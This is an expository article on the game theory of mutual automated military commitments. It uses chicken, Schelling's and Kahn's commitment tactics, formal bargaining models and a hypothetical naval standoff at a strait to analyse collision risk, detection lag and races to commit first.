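# Mutual automated commitments in military crises: what happens when both sides give up the ability to back down

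## The game of chicken and the decision to automate a force

A mutual automated commitment arises when two opposing militaries each let machines control their response in a crisis, under rules that people can no longer override in time. The usual starting point is chicken, a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers head for each other down the middle of a road. Each most wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Biologists study the same structure as the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for something that isn't worth the harm of a serious fight. Strategists took up chicken during the Cold War because two governments in a nuclear crisis seemed to be in the same position as the drivers. Each wanted the other to back down, and neither wanted the war that would follow if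 both refused.

A state cannot easily stay out of such a game because, as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out, a player who refuses to play against an insistent opponent has in effect swerved. For example, a government that declines to contest a border post has given it up.

The table below puts numbers on the game. A is one side and B the other, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
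|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The scale of the payoffs is arbitrary. The game is chicken because each side prefers winning to a draw, a draw to giving way, and giving way to a clash. A government that would rather fight than give way is not playing chicken. It will stand firm whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by giving up the ability to back down.

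An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which neither side randomises: A stands firm and B yields, or B stands firm and A yields. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could switch to standing firm and get 1 instead of 0. A clash is not one either, because either side could yield and lose 1 instead of 10. The payoffs in the table don't determine which side yields.

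The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding. Suppose B stands firm with probability *p*. If A stands firm, it loses 10 with probability *p* and gains 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 11*p*. If A yields, it loses 1 with probability *p* and gets 0 otherwise, an average of −*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.1, and the same calculation applies to B, so each side stands firm one time in ten. Both yield in 81% of crises, one side wins in 18%, and they collide in 1%. The average payoff is −0.1 each, a little worse than if both had yielded.

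That 0.1 is also a threshold, since a side does better to yield if it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to stand firm, and to stand firm if it thinks the chance is below 10%. The threshold falls as the cost of a clash rises. If a clash costs *C* instead of 10, each side stands firm with probability 1/*C* and the two collide with probability 1/*C*², so at a cost of 1,000 the risk falls to one in a million. In this model, raising the cost of a clash makes it much less likely, but only while both sides can still yield.

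### Throwing out the steering wheel

A side makes a commitment when it removes or heavily penalises its own option to yield in order to change what the other side does. Suppose A visibly removes its option to yield, the top row, before B chooses. B can then yield and lose 1 or stand firm and lose 10, so B yields and A gains 1. Giving up an option leaves A better off because only B can now avoid the clash.

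A large enough penalty can have the same effect. Against a firm rival, A loses 1 by yielding and 10 by clashing, so a fine on yielding has to exceed 9 before A prefers to clash. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gave a peaceful example. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Such a commitment lasts only as long as the other side cannot reach the person with the power to cancel it, and the same is true of a weapon that its manufacturer or a minister can switch off.

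Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, gave the best-known description of the tactic in *On Escalation* (1965). In the passage, quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who’s the chicken in Trump’s high-stakes game?*, a "skillful" driver gets into the car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window to show everyone how drunk he is. He wears glasses so dark that he obviously can't see much. Once the car is at speed, he "takes the steering wheel and throws it out the window". In the Globe and Mail's paraphrase, Kahn adds that the other driver must be watching and must not throw out his own wheel at the same time.

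Kahn warned that the probability of war from chicken "being played once too often may be very high", in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in its July 1965 review of the book. The table illustrates his point. Even if each crisis carries only a 1% risk of collision, independent of the others, the chance of at least one collision passes one half by the 69th crisis.

Kahn's driver uses two different tactics. The whisky and dark glasses make him unreliable, so he might or might not swerve, while the missing steering wheel makes it certain that he won't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne draws this distinction for automated forces, separating threats that leave something to chance from those that leave nothing to chance. He credits the steering wheel to Schelling, but attaches the same two provisos to the second kind of threat as Kahn did: the adversary has to know that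 the wheel is gone, and one has to hope that the adversary still has a wheel.

### Two fleets at a strait

A hypothetical case shows what might play the part of the steering wheel in a military crisis. Two fleets, North and South, face each other across a strait, and both governments claim a shoal in the middle. Each fleet has uncrewed vessels on its own side. Each admiral can switch them to a single rule: sail to the shoal, hold position, and fire on anything that crosses a line around it. Once switched, the vessels accept no orders for twelve hours. If neither fleet moves, both score 0. If one takes the shoal unopposed, it scores 1 and the other scores −1. If both sides' vessels arrive, each group crosses the other's line, both open fire, and both sides score −10.

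Suppose North automates its force first and South learns of it at once. South's admiral can hold her vessels back and lose the shoal, or send them into a battle that North can no longer call off. She holds them back, so North's inability to back down wins it the shoal without a shot.

Suppose now that news travels more slowly. North switches at 02:00, but its announcement does not reach South, or does not convince anyone there, until 03:00. That hour is the detection lag, the time between one side's commitment and the other side's learning of it and believing it. South switches at 02:20, and its message also takes an hour to get through. Although the clock times differ, the two commitments are simultaneous for the purposes of the game, because each side committed before learning of the other's move. By 03:30 both admirals know that their vessels will meet at the shoal at dawn in a locked-in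 collision, a battle that neither of them wants or can prevent. Schelling's bargainers who exchange binding offers by post face the same lag, since each may sign before the other's letter arrives.

Without the lag, South would have known in time and held back. The admirals would be back in an ordinary game of chicken at half past three if there were no twelve-hour lockout. The next few hours would still be dangerous, but they could choose to back down.

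States had ways to make backing down harder long before they had uncrewed vessels. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, lists some from the nuclear age, such as delegating launch authority to junior officers, making public threats, and putting weapons on hair-trigger alert. With each of these, barring a mechanical failure, somebody still has to decide to fire. An automated system may take that decision away, and the consequences of firing will not stop it unless its designers program it to weigh them. The paper describes this as a more literal way of throwing out the wheel. The older methods mostly lowered the payoff for yielding in the table, and a rival could always wonder whether they had lowered it enough, whereas an automated system can remove the row for yielding altogether.

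### Who can still stop the machine

How far a weapon removes the option to back down depends on how much control its designers leave to people. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, sets out a three-part scale from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, people select and engage the targets. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and engages them, but a supervisor can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine does both without supervision.

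An automated force does not commit its owner to a course of action if an admiral must approve each shot, because the admiral can still decline. A rival who knows this will see the deployment as a show of resolve at most. A force that acts without human approval does commit its owner, but the commitment depends on the rule the force follows. For example, vessels programmed to turn away from every contact would commit their owner to yielding.

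The middle setting is harder to classify because it depends on how much time the supervisor has to intervene. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun system that US Navy ships use as a last defence against incoming missiles. Waiting for a sailor's approval could lose the ship, so the crew can set the gun to find and engage missiles by itself. At such speeds, he argues, a supervisor is irrelevant at best. People may also leave an override unused when they have time to use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recounts how, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. The accident was caused by misidentification and had nothing to do with bargaining, but it is a reason not to count every override button as a preserved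 option to yield.

The confrontation in the strait unfolds more slowly than a missile attack. Vessels take hours to reach the shoal, and a supervisor with a working radio could turn them round. So a force with a human on the loop is committed only if the clash unfolds faster than people can recognise and stop it, or if the supervisor loses contact. Leys notes that autonomous weapons suit battles in which an enemy attacks communications, and that commanders may cut wireless links themselves to keep hackers out. A fleet could therefore lose its supervision during a crisis. For example, South might jam North's signals to weaken its vessels and leave nobody able to call them off.

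Leys reports that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory body, objects to the loop scale because it puts too much weight on the computer and too little on the collaboration between computer and operator. A system may steer itself while a person controls its weapons, and this division may shift during a mission. The Board's account is surely a better description of how the machines work, but commitment depends only on whether anybody can still make the force give way before the clash.

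### Being seen and being believed

A commitment works only if the rival sees it, believes it, and expects nobody to undo it in time. In the game of chicken, a driver can meet all three conditions by throwing the steering wheel onto the road in plain view. A rival can't see a setting in a vessel's software, so a state that commits this way needs some other means of showing that the setting is real and won't be reversed in time.

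In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a commitment fails the first test. The Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone attacks. It switches the device on a few days before the planned announcement, and the attack comes in between, so the Soviet government has accepted all the danger of the commitment without deterring anyone.

Another difficulty is whether the other side will believe the commitment. Payne illustrates this with a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover, which has cartoon eyes that turn towards a pedestrian about to step into the road. The car will stop for her regardless, but Payne thinks the eyes are meant to make her unsure of that, so that people don't walk into traffic whenever they like. An outward display can thus suggest one rule while the software follows another. North could announce that its vessels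 accept no orders while secretly keeping a recall code. South, knowing that North could do this, might discount the announcement even if it were true.

However, by the threshold worked out from the table, South should hold back once it puts the chance that North's vessels will fight above 10%, so it does not need to be certain. This means that even machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, including their owners, can deter a rival to some extent. Payne imagines such a system, which he calls a Universal Schelling Machine, with the power to escalate by itself. He thinks its obscure workings should make everyone hesitate, which would help stability. But this fear helps the machine's owner only if the rival has not switched on a machine of its own. If both sides' machines are running, Payne sees no clear point at which either would back down, since neither feels fear as people do.

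A commitment is most persuasive when the rival can predict exactly what the machine will do. But Leys argues that a more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable autonomous one, so any weapon worth having has some unpredictability built in. If he is right, militaries have a lasting reason to make their systems hard to predict, and a fleet designed to win the battle at the shoal will be bad at persuading the other side not to come.

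### The collision and the prize

The table gives the probability of a locked-in collision only at the extremes. A clash is certain if both sides are certain to commit to standing firm, and has a 1% chance in the mixed equilibrium if neither side can commit. Between these extremes, the probability depends on the detection lag, what each side believes about the other, and whether a commitment can still respond to the rival's.

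The other question is whether the advantage of committing first pushes states to automate early. A side that commits first, and whose rival sees the commitment in time, gets a payoff of 1 instead of the −0.1 it would get from random play. This gain is the first-mover advantage in commitment, and governments competing for it would be in a commitment race. Two other pressures can look similar. First-strike advantage is the military gain from attacking before the other side does, and a speed race is competition to automate because faster forces fight better, whatever the effect on credibility. Writers on the subject sometimes confuse these pressures. Leys says that an intensifying first-mover advantage gives states an incentive to build autonomous weapons now and ask strategic questions later, but he has just described the Phalanx, where the pressure to automate comes from reaction time. A navy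 buys that gun to survive a missile attack, not to prove that it cannot back down.

How hard two sides race to commit first may not predict how often both end up unable to back down. A fierce race might rarely end that way if the slower side always learned of the first move in time and gave way. Two navies that had automated purely for speed, with no thought of bargaining, might also discover in a crisis that neither could recall its vessels. In one respect that would be worse than a deliberate commitment, because neither navy would have thought to announce that its vessels could not be recalled.

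## Models in which both sides commit at once

Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes how two commitments can collide. Schelling imagines a culture where everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller know each other's limits, so whoever first names a price with those words gets it.

He then makes the two bargain by letter. An offer binds its author as soon as it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller's letter, at $19,000, is already in the post, the house stays unsold, even though each would have preferred the other's price to no sale. So before signing, each has to judge how likely it is that the other has already signed, or will sign before the letter arrives.

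A bargainer gains an advantage if the other side knows that no letter can reach him, because then only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate. A navy at the strait might gain the same advantage by visibly switching off its own receivers. Sometimes only one side can commit. Schelling notes that if only some people belong to the cult that believes in the oath, its members can make final offers while everyone else can only haggle. Similarly, a navy with a crew on every ship could only haggle with a navy that can lock its vessels.

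Schelling also suggests that parties who both fear a stalemate can agree to negotiate in secret, since neither can stake its public reputation on an offer the public never hears about. Secrecy would not help against automated forces, because a lockout binds a vessel whether or not anyone has heard of it.

### Committing or waiting

Schelling gave no probability for the stalemate, but we can estimate one roughly from the payoffs in the game of chicken. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model. Before a crisis begins, North and South each decide whether to lock their vessels into taking the shoal or to wait. Each learns the other's decision only after making its own. If one side waits and finds its rival locked in, it gives way. If both wait, their admirals play ordinary chicken, which has an expected payoff of −0.1 for each side when both randomise.

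| | South waits | South commits |
|---|---|---|
| **North waits** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **North commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

As in ordinary chicken, in two of the equilibria one navy commits and takes the shoal without a battle while the other waits. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either navy could then commit and get 1 instead of −0.1.

An outcome with a single winner requires both governments to expect the same winner. They might infer who that is from geography or a clear difference in strength. If they can't, the game still has a mixed equilibrium in which both commit with the same probability. Suppose South commits with probability *r*. North's average payoff is 1 − 11*r* if it commits and −0.1 − 0.9*r* if it waits. The two are equal when *r* is 1.1 divided by 10.1, or about 0.109. South's payoffs are likewise equal when North commits with this probability.

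Both navies then commit in about 1.2% of crises, and their vessels fight. Both wait in about 79%, and ordinary chicken ends in a clash in one of every hundred of those, which adds another 0.8%. The total risk of a clash is about 2%, twice what it was without the chance to commit. When there is no clash, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so each side's average payoff is −10 times the probability of a clash. That payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2, so both governments would be better off if neither could commit. Over a series of independent crises, the chance of at least one clash passes one half by the 35th crisis instead of the 69th.

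The doubling depends on what happens when both sides wait. If diplomats could always arrange a draw when both waited, worth 0 to each side, each navy would commit with probability 0.1 and the total risk would be 1%, the same as in chicken without commitments.

### Demands that may be impossible to withdraw

Economists have mostly studied commitment in bargaining over something divisible, such as money. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to turn Schelling's argument into a formal model. In Dutta's slightly simpler version, two players announce at the same moment what share of a prize they demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole prize, each player gets its demand and half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each player privately learns its penalty for backing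 down. With probability *q* the penalty exceeds the value of the entire prize, so the player will never back down. Otherwise there is no penalty. Each player then sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick they get nothing.

Suppose *q* is 0.2 and South demands half. North could safely demand the other half, but it considers asking for 60%. There is a 4% chance that neither side can back down and North gets nothing. There is a 16% chance that only South can back down, in which case North gets 60%, and a 16% chance that only North can, in which case it gets the half South offered. In the remaining 64% of cases, both give way and split the difference, so North gets 55%. North's average is 52.8%, which is more than the half it could safely demand.

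South can reason in the same way. In the equilibrium Dutta constructs for this value of *q*, both sides demand 60%, reach an impasse 4% of the time, and get 48% each on average. He proves that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of an impasse. Crawford had reached the same conclusion for small values of *q* and found that equilibria without an impasse typically exist when *q* is large.

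Unreliable commitments cause more trouble than reliable ones because, as *q* falls, the chance that both sides are stuck (*q*²) shrinks faster than the chance that only the rival can give way. At a *q* of 0.2, North is four times as likely to get its full demand as to reach an impasse, while at a *q* of 0.8, an impasse is four times as likely.

Dutta then asks what happens if both sides can see what each would lose by backing down before they decide whether to concede. He thinks this is common in politics and gives the example of a dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

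Public costs do not remove the risk of an impasse if they can only be zero or prohibitive. The risk can disappear if intermediate costs are possible and each side observes them with a small error. A larger demand then leaves the rival less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to hold out, which gives both sides a reason to ask for less. Dutta finds no impasse when both sides face the same uncertain cost, or when their costs are independent but tend to be high. A military lockout is closer to the all-or-nothing case, because a recall order either reaches the vessels or doesn't. Two navies using lockouts would therefore get little benefit from this moderating effect.

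### Attempts that sometimes fail

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two bargainers who can each stay flexible or pay a small cost to bind themselves to a share. If both stay flexible, they agree on some division, such as half each. If only one is bound, the flexible one takes what is left. If both are bound to shares that add up to more than the whole, neither gets anything.

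Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains how their argument eliminates moderate demands. Binding oneself to half or less is pointless, because committing reduces a bargainer's payoff and a flexible bargainer gets at least as much without it. Once both sides know this, neither expects to meet a demand below half, and demands between half and the whole become pointless too. For example, a bargainer who would demand 80% does better to demand everything eight times in ten and stay flexible the other two. Against a flexible rival, this mixture averages 90%. Against a rival who has claimed more than half, a demand for 80% always ends in conflict, while the mixture sometimes avoids both the conflict and the loss from committing. The only remaining options are demanding everything and staying flexible.

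Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes when commitments never fail. In two, one side takes the whole prize. In the third, both sides randomise and conflict is very likely. If committing reduces a side's payoff by 1% of the prize, and flexible bargainers would split the prize evenly, each side demands everything 98% of the time and conflict occurs in 96% of cases.

The result changes when an attempt to commit succeeds only with some probability *q* below 1. The equilibria in which only one side commits disappear, and conflict occurs with probability *q*². Suppose South is certain to attempt to claim everything. If South's attempt succeeds, North gets nothing whether it has committed or not. If South's attempt fails, North gets half the prize by being flexible and all of it by being committed. North should therefore attempt to commit too, unless the attempt would use up more than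 it is expected to gain. When *q* is 0.9, the attempt raises North's expected share by 4.5 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to South, so the two sides end up in conflict 81% of the time. Each gets less than a tenth of the prize on average, although they could have had half each.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lists the conditions behind this result. The commitments are irreversible and take little to make, the sides can attempt them only before negotiations start, and any attempt may fail. If the commitments instead lapse after each round of offers, the two sides agree immediately. The commitments of the vessels in the strait would also lapse, but only after twelve hours, and the vessels would have met by then.

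Dutta objects to the fixed probability of success. In an earlier version of his paper, he asks why a device would force a bargainer to back down at random, whatever the other side did. A politician who finds that backing down would do him little harm can still choose to hold firm. The objection is weaker for machines, since a lockout could fail for a technical reason unrelated to the size of the demand. But a failed lockout would only return the decision to the admiral, who could also still hold firm.

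### When the clash is a war

The *q*² result does not carry over to chicken, so it does not show that two automated fleets would be more likely to fight the better their lockouts worked. In the bargaining model, conflict is no worse than conceding everything, because both leave a side with nothing. In the naval example, a side loses 1 by giving way at the shoal and 10 in a battle, so an attempt to commit risks a great deal.

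The same reasoning applies to the payoffs from chicken. Suppose attempts to commit cost almost nothing and a navy whose attempt fails can still choose freely. If South waits, North gains by making an attempt. If South is certain to make one, North's own attempt matters only when it succeeds. North then averages 1 − 11*q* if locked in and −0.1 − 0.9*q* if free, where *q* is the chance that South's attempt succeeds. These are the same expressions as in the choice between committing and waiting, and they are again equal when *q* is about 11%. An attempt is North's best choice whatever South does only if attempts succeed less often than that.

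Above that level, it is no longer an equilibrium for both navies to attempt a lockout every time. In the symmetric outcome, each navy attempts lockouts less often as its lockout becomes more reliable. Each attempts one in about 22% of crises if lockouts hold half the time, and in about 11% if they always hold. In both cases, each navy ends up locked in about 11% of the time, and the total risk of a collision stays near 2%. The *q*² formula, by contrast, gives a 25% chance of conflict when lockouts hold half the time.

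How far the bargaining result applies depends on how much worse a clash is than yielding. The table below repeats the illustration with different losses from a clash, keeping the loss from yielding at 1. The last two columns assume that each side randomises, and the last also assumes that commitments never fail.

| Cost of a clash | An attempt is always best if it succeeds less often than | Collision risk without commitment | Collision risk with commitment |
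|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

As the loss from a clash falls towards the loss from yielding, the success rate in the second column rises to 100% and chicken becomes something like the game of Ellingsen and Miettinen. Their result applies fairly well to a contest over fishing rights in which a collision means losing a few uncrewed boats, but poorly to a nuclear crisis.

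### How both sides can commit and still avoid a clash

In several other models, both sides can commit themselves without reaching an impasse. In one group of results, the bargainers know from the start what it will cost to back down. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two players who claim shares of a prize at the same time and can later back down at a cost. The model has only one equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with that player's marginal cost of backing down. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) explains that the players waste nothing in this equilibrium.

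Dutta gets a similar result from a model in which the players have only one chance to concede. If each player's penalty for backing down equals the share it gives up, each ends up with between a third and two thirds of the prize, and the two shares always add up to the whole. If North's penalty is instead three times the share it gives up, and South's is unchanged, North gets between 60% and 80%.

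In this model, demanding too much backfires. If North claims nearly everything, South would get almost nothing by conceding and would also incur a penalty, so it would rather hold out and have no deal. South can then claim somewhat more than North offered, and North will back down because it still has something to gain from a deal. Both players can work this out in advance, so they make compatible demands. The argument requires a prize that can be shared and costs that both can measure. A shoal that only one navy can hold cannot be shared, though the two governments might share the fish around it.

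Other economists have studied commitments that are perfectly binding, free to make, and made by both sides at once. In *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), each player first rules out some of its own actions, as a general rules out retreat by burning the bridge behind his troops, and then chooses among the rest. If players can only commit to a single action or stay completely flexible, they achieve little, because the only results are the equilibria of the original game and some of those in which one player leads and the other follows. In chicken, these are the outcomes in which one side wins and there is no clash.

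Players who can rule out a range of actions while keeping a choice within it can reach many more outcomes. Bade and colleagues apply this to tax competition, where two countries that each rule out very low rates can slow a race to the bottom. These outcomes are almost never fully efficient, but according to the published version of the paper, *Bilateral Commitment* (2009), in some games they leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Renou found in *Commitment games* (2009) that when this game is repeated a fixed number of times, the power to commit can even lead to full efficiency.

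Even a small penalty for committing can change what players do. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) slightly reduce a player's payoff for each commitment. Once one player has committed to a single action, the other is strictly better off not committing, because it can give the same response without the penalty. They show that in games where both players want to coordinate on the same result, having the option to commit is enough to produce that result without either player needing to use it, but that this does not hold for games in general.

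These results do not show that two navies would avoid a collision. Bade and colleagues consider only equilibria in which neither player randomises, so each player correctly expects what the other will do. Dutta and Ishii make the same restriction for the stages in which players commit. These restrictions exclude the 1.2% of crises in the illustration in which both navies commit because neither knew the other would. The models do establish that the ability to commit is not dangerous by itself; the danger in chicken comes from not knowing who will use it.

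Repeated encounters can also moderate commitments. In Pei's model, two players divide a new prize every round, and each division becomes the default for the next round. Nobody ever commits to less than the whole prize without this link between rounds, but with it there are equilibria in which both players commit to an equal share in almost every round, provided they are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. Dutta reaches a similar conclusion in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although other equilibria involve delay. In Pei's model a conflict destroys only the current round's prize. That could be true for two coastguards that meet at the same shoal every summer, but after a war the two sides may not bargain again on the same terms.

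### Leaders who tie their hands in public

Political leaders usually bind themselves in a crisis by making a retreat embarrassing. Schelling gives an example from wage bargaining, where union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until the officials would lose their posts by accepting less than $2. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon built a model of international crises around this kind of penalty, which he called an audience cost. Dutta uses it as a leading example of a penalty for backing down.

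In Fearon's model, each government can attack, back down, or let the crisis continue, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more political damage a leader suffers at home for retreating. If both hold out long enough, retreat becomes worse than war for both. At the shoal, if each day of confrontation added 1 to the damage from yielding, yielding would be worse than a battle from the tenth day. Both governments would then be locked in, although either could have left the crisis with little damage in the first week.

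Holding out for a few more days also signals resolve, because a government that is unwilling to fight will usually back down early. A crisis of this kind can therefore show which side is more determined before either loses the ability to back down. An automated lockout skips this process by binding the navy in a single step, possibly before its rival has learned anything about its resolve.

Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) studied two negotiators who can both make public demands before they start to bargain. Dutta describes their model as a version of Muthoo's in which the negotiators keep exchanging offers after making incompatible demands, and each incurs a penalty proportional to how far the final deal falls short of its demand. A public demand gives a negotiator leverage if the other has made none. When both face similar penalties, both make high demands and their leverage largely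 cancels out. They still reach a deal, but it gives each less than it promised, and each is penalized at home for the shortfall. Both would have done better if neither had been able to make a public demand. Dutta notes that this loss disappears only as the negotiators become so patient that delay does them no harm.

In Leventoglu and Tarar's model, each negotiator commits in the hope of gaining an advantage, and both end up worse off. The talks don't break down, because a negotiator can still break the commitment, accept a loss of votes, and sign. Two fleets that accept no orders could not back out this way, and their losses would have to come from battle.

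### What makes a collision likely

In these models, two navies that understand their situation and would lose far more from a battle than from giving way could both commit at once, but this is unlikely. The total risk in the illustration is about 2% if each government correctly estimates how often the other commits. Governments with new weapons and few past crises to learn from have no good way to make that estimate.

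Errors in estimating a rival's chance of committing could raise the risk a great deal. With the payoffs for the shoal, a government should commit if it thinks its rival is less than 10.9% likely to do so. If both governments put the chance at 5%, both commit and a collision is certain, even though each acted sensibly on its own estimate. If three governments in ten underestimate this chance and commit, while the other seven wait, two governments drawn at random from the ten would collide about 9.5% of the time, nearly five times the risk in the mixed equilibrium. A shared belief about who will yield can reduce the risk to zero. The models also assume that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, which becomes less realistic as the detection lag gets shorter.

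The risk also depends on how bad a clash looks to the people who decide on the lockout. If they judge it to be only twice as bad as yielding, the illustrative risk is 40%. Uncrewed vessels may make a clash look less bad to governments, since a battle between machines kills no sailors and a minister could regard it as a loss of equipment. If the battle then spread to crewed ships or targets on shore, it would be far worse than both governments had assumed when they decided to commit.

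## Models of timing and the race to commit first

In a real crisis, two governments rarely commit at the same instant, and the slower one may learn of the other's commitment in time to hold back. A model that includes timing has to specify which side is bound first and how quickly the other finds out.

### What the first side gains

If South can see that North's vessels are locked, North gets the shoal. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove a more general result for two-player games with an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their options. Borderline cases aside, a player who can bind itself first, and be seen to do so by the other, does strictly better than in that equilibrium, unless its equilibrium strategy already gives it the best guaranteed result. For example, a submarine captain hiding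 from a hunter gains nothing by publishing his patrol route. This exception doesn't apply to chicken, because the best guarantee comes from always yielding, which never loses more than 1, whereas in the mixed equilibrium each side stands firm one time in ten.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. They focus mainly on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared public ledger beyond their creator's control, but they start with a military example. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In Landis and Schwartzbach's variation, enemy spies can read the letters, and the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation.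 The enemy wins by committing first, because a prime minister who orders retaliation brings on the attack and one who forbids it leaves Britain vulnerable.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, whatever the order. Chicken is not resilient, because whoever commits first can guarantee itself a payoff of 1. Small details of the rules can determine whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. One is resilient, but the other lets a seller force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived.

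They also prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit is still resilient when fewer can. So if one side's power to commit changes the outcome, giving the other side the same power does not make the game resilient again. South would not recover its position at the strait by buying its own lockouts if North could still commit first.

In this model, the players commit in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier commitments before making its own. This assumption is reasonable for contracts on a public ledger, but at sea, South may commit its vessels before it learns that North has already committed.

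### Committing before the news arrives

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model. North and South each pick a random moment within a window of *T* days and lock their vessels at that moment, unless they have already learned of the other's lockout. Each side learns of the other's lockout *d* days after it happens, so both are bound if their chosen moments are less than *d* days apart.

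Each possible pair of moments is a point in a square with sides of *T* days, with North's moment along one side and South's along the other. The points where the moments are at least *d* days apart form two triangles in opposite corners. Together, the triangles make a smaller square with sides of *T* − *d*. The slower side therefore learns in time with probability (1 − *d*/*T*)², and both are bound with probability 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)².

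With a 30-day window and a three-day lag, the chance that both sides are bound is 19%. If each side hurries for fear of being second, and the window shrinks to six days with the same lag, the chance rises to 75%.

| Detection lag | Both bound, 30-day window | Both bound, 6-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 6.6% | 31% |
| 3 days | 19% | 75% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of the lag to the window. To bring the risk in the six-day window back down to 19%, the two sides would have to cut the lag from three days to about 14 hours. That may be difficult, because a rival's analysts may take days to decide whether an announced lockout is real.

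These percentages assume that both governments intend to lock their vessels unless they hear something. A government that knew about the lag might stay out of the race. In the earlier choice between committing and waiting, each side committed in only about 11% of crises because two commitments always led to a battle. Here, two commitments lead to a battle only if they come too close together.

Let *k* be the chance that both sides end up bound if both race. Otherwise each side is equally likely to win 1 or lose 1, so its average payoff when both race is −10*k*. A side that stays out while its rival races gets −1, so when *k* is below 10%, racing is better even against a rival who is certain to race. When *k* is higher, each side races with probability 1.1/(10*k* + 0.1) in the symmetric equilibrium.

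| Chance that both are bound if both race | How often each side races | Total risk of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | always | 5% |
| 10% | always | 10% |
| 19% | 55% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 11% | 2.0% |

The last column includes the small risk of a clash in ordinary chicken when both sides stay out of the race. The total is highest when the lag is short enough to make racing attractive but long enough that both sides fairly often commit before either learns of the other's commitment. In a 30-day window, cutting the lag from three days to a day and a half would raise the risk from 6% to almost 10%. The lag would have to fall below about 22 hours before the risk dropped back below 6%. Better surveillance could therefore make a crisis more dangerous at first if governments respond by racing more often.

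A long lag makes governments cautious only if they know about it. The 75% risk applies when two governments hurry without allowing for the delay, perhaps because each assumes the other will hear at once.

### Moving earlier and earlier

The window may shrink because each side wants to move just before the other. Economists call this a pre-emption game. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. Waiting can make adoption cheaper, but a firm that expects its rival to adopt in June may do better by adopting in May. The rival can anticipate this and consider April. The date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of pre-emption leaves two firms with equal profits, although this need not hold with more than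 two.

The shoal example shows how a race to commit first can cancel the advantage of winning. In this illustration, a reliable lockout will be ready in two years, and each month of early deployment lowers a navy's payoff by 0.1 through wasted money and faulty vessels. Each navy sees at once when the other commits. A navy that commits *m* months early gets 1 − 0.1*m*, while the other gets −1. Going first is better as long as *m* is below 20, so one navy commits 20 months before the system is ready. It wins the shoal, but its payoff falls to −1, the same as the loser's. Both navies would have done better if neither could commit, since each would then expect −0.1.

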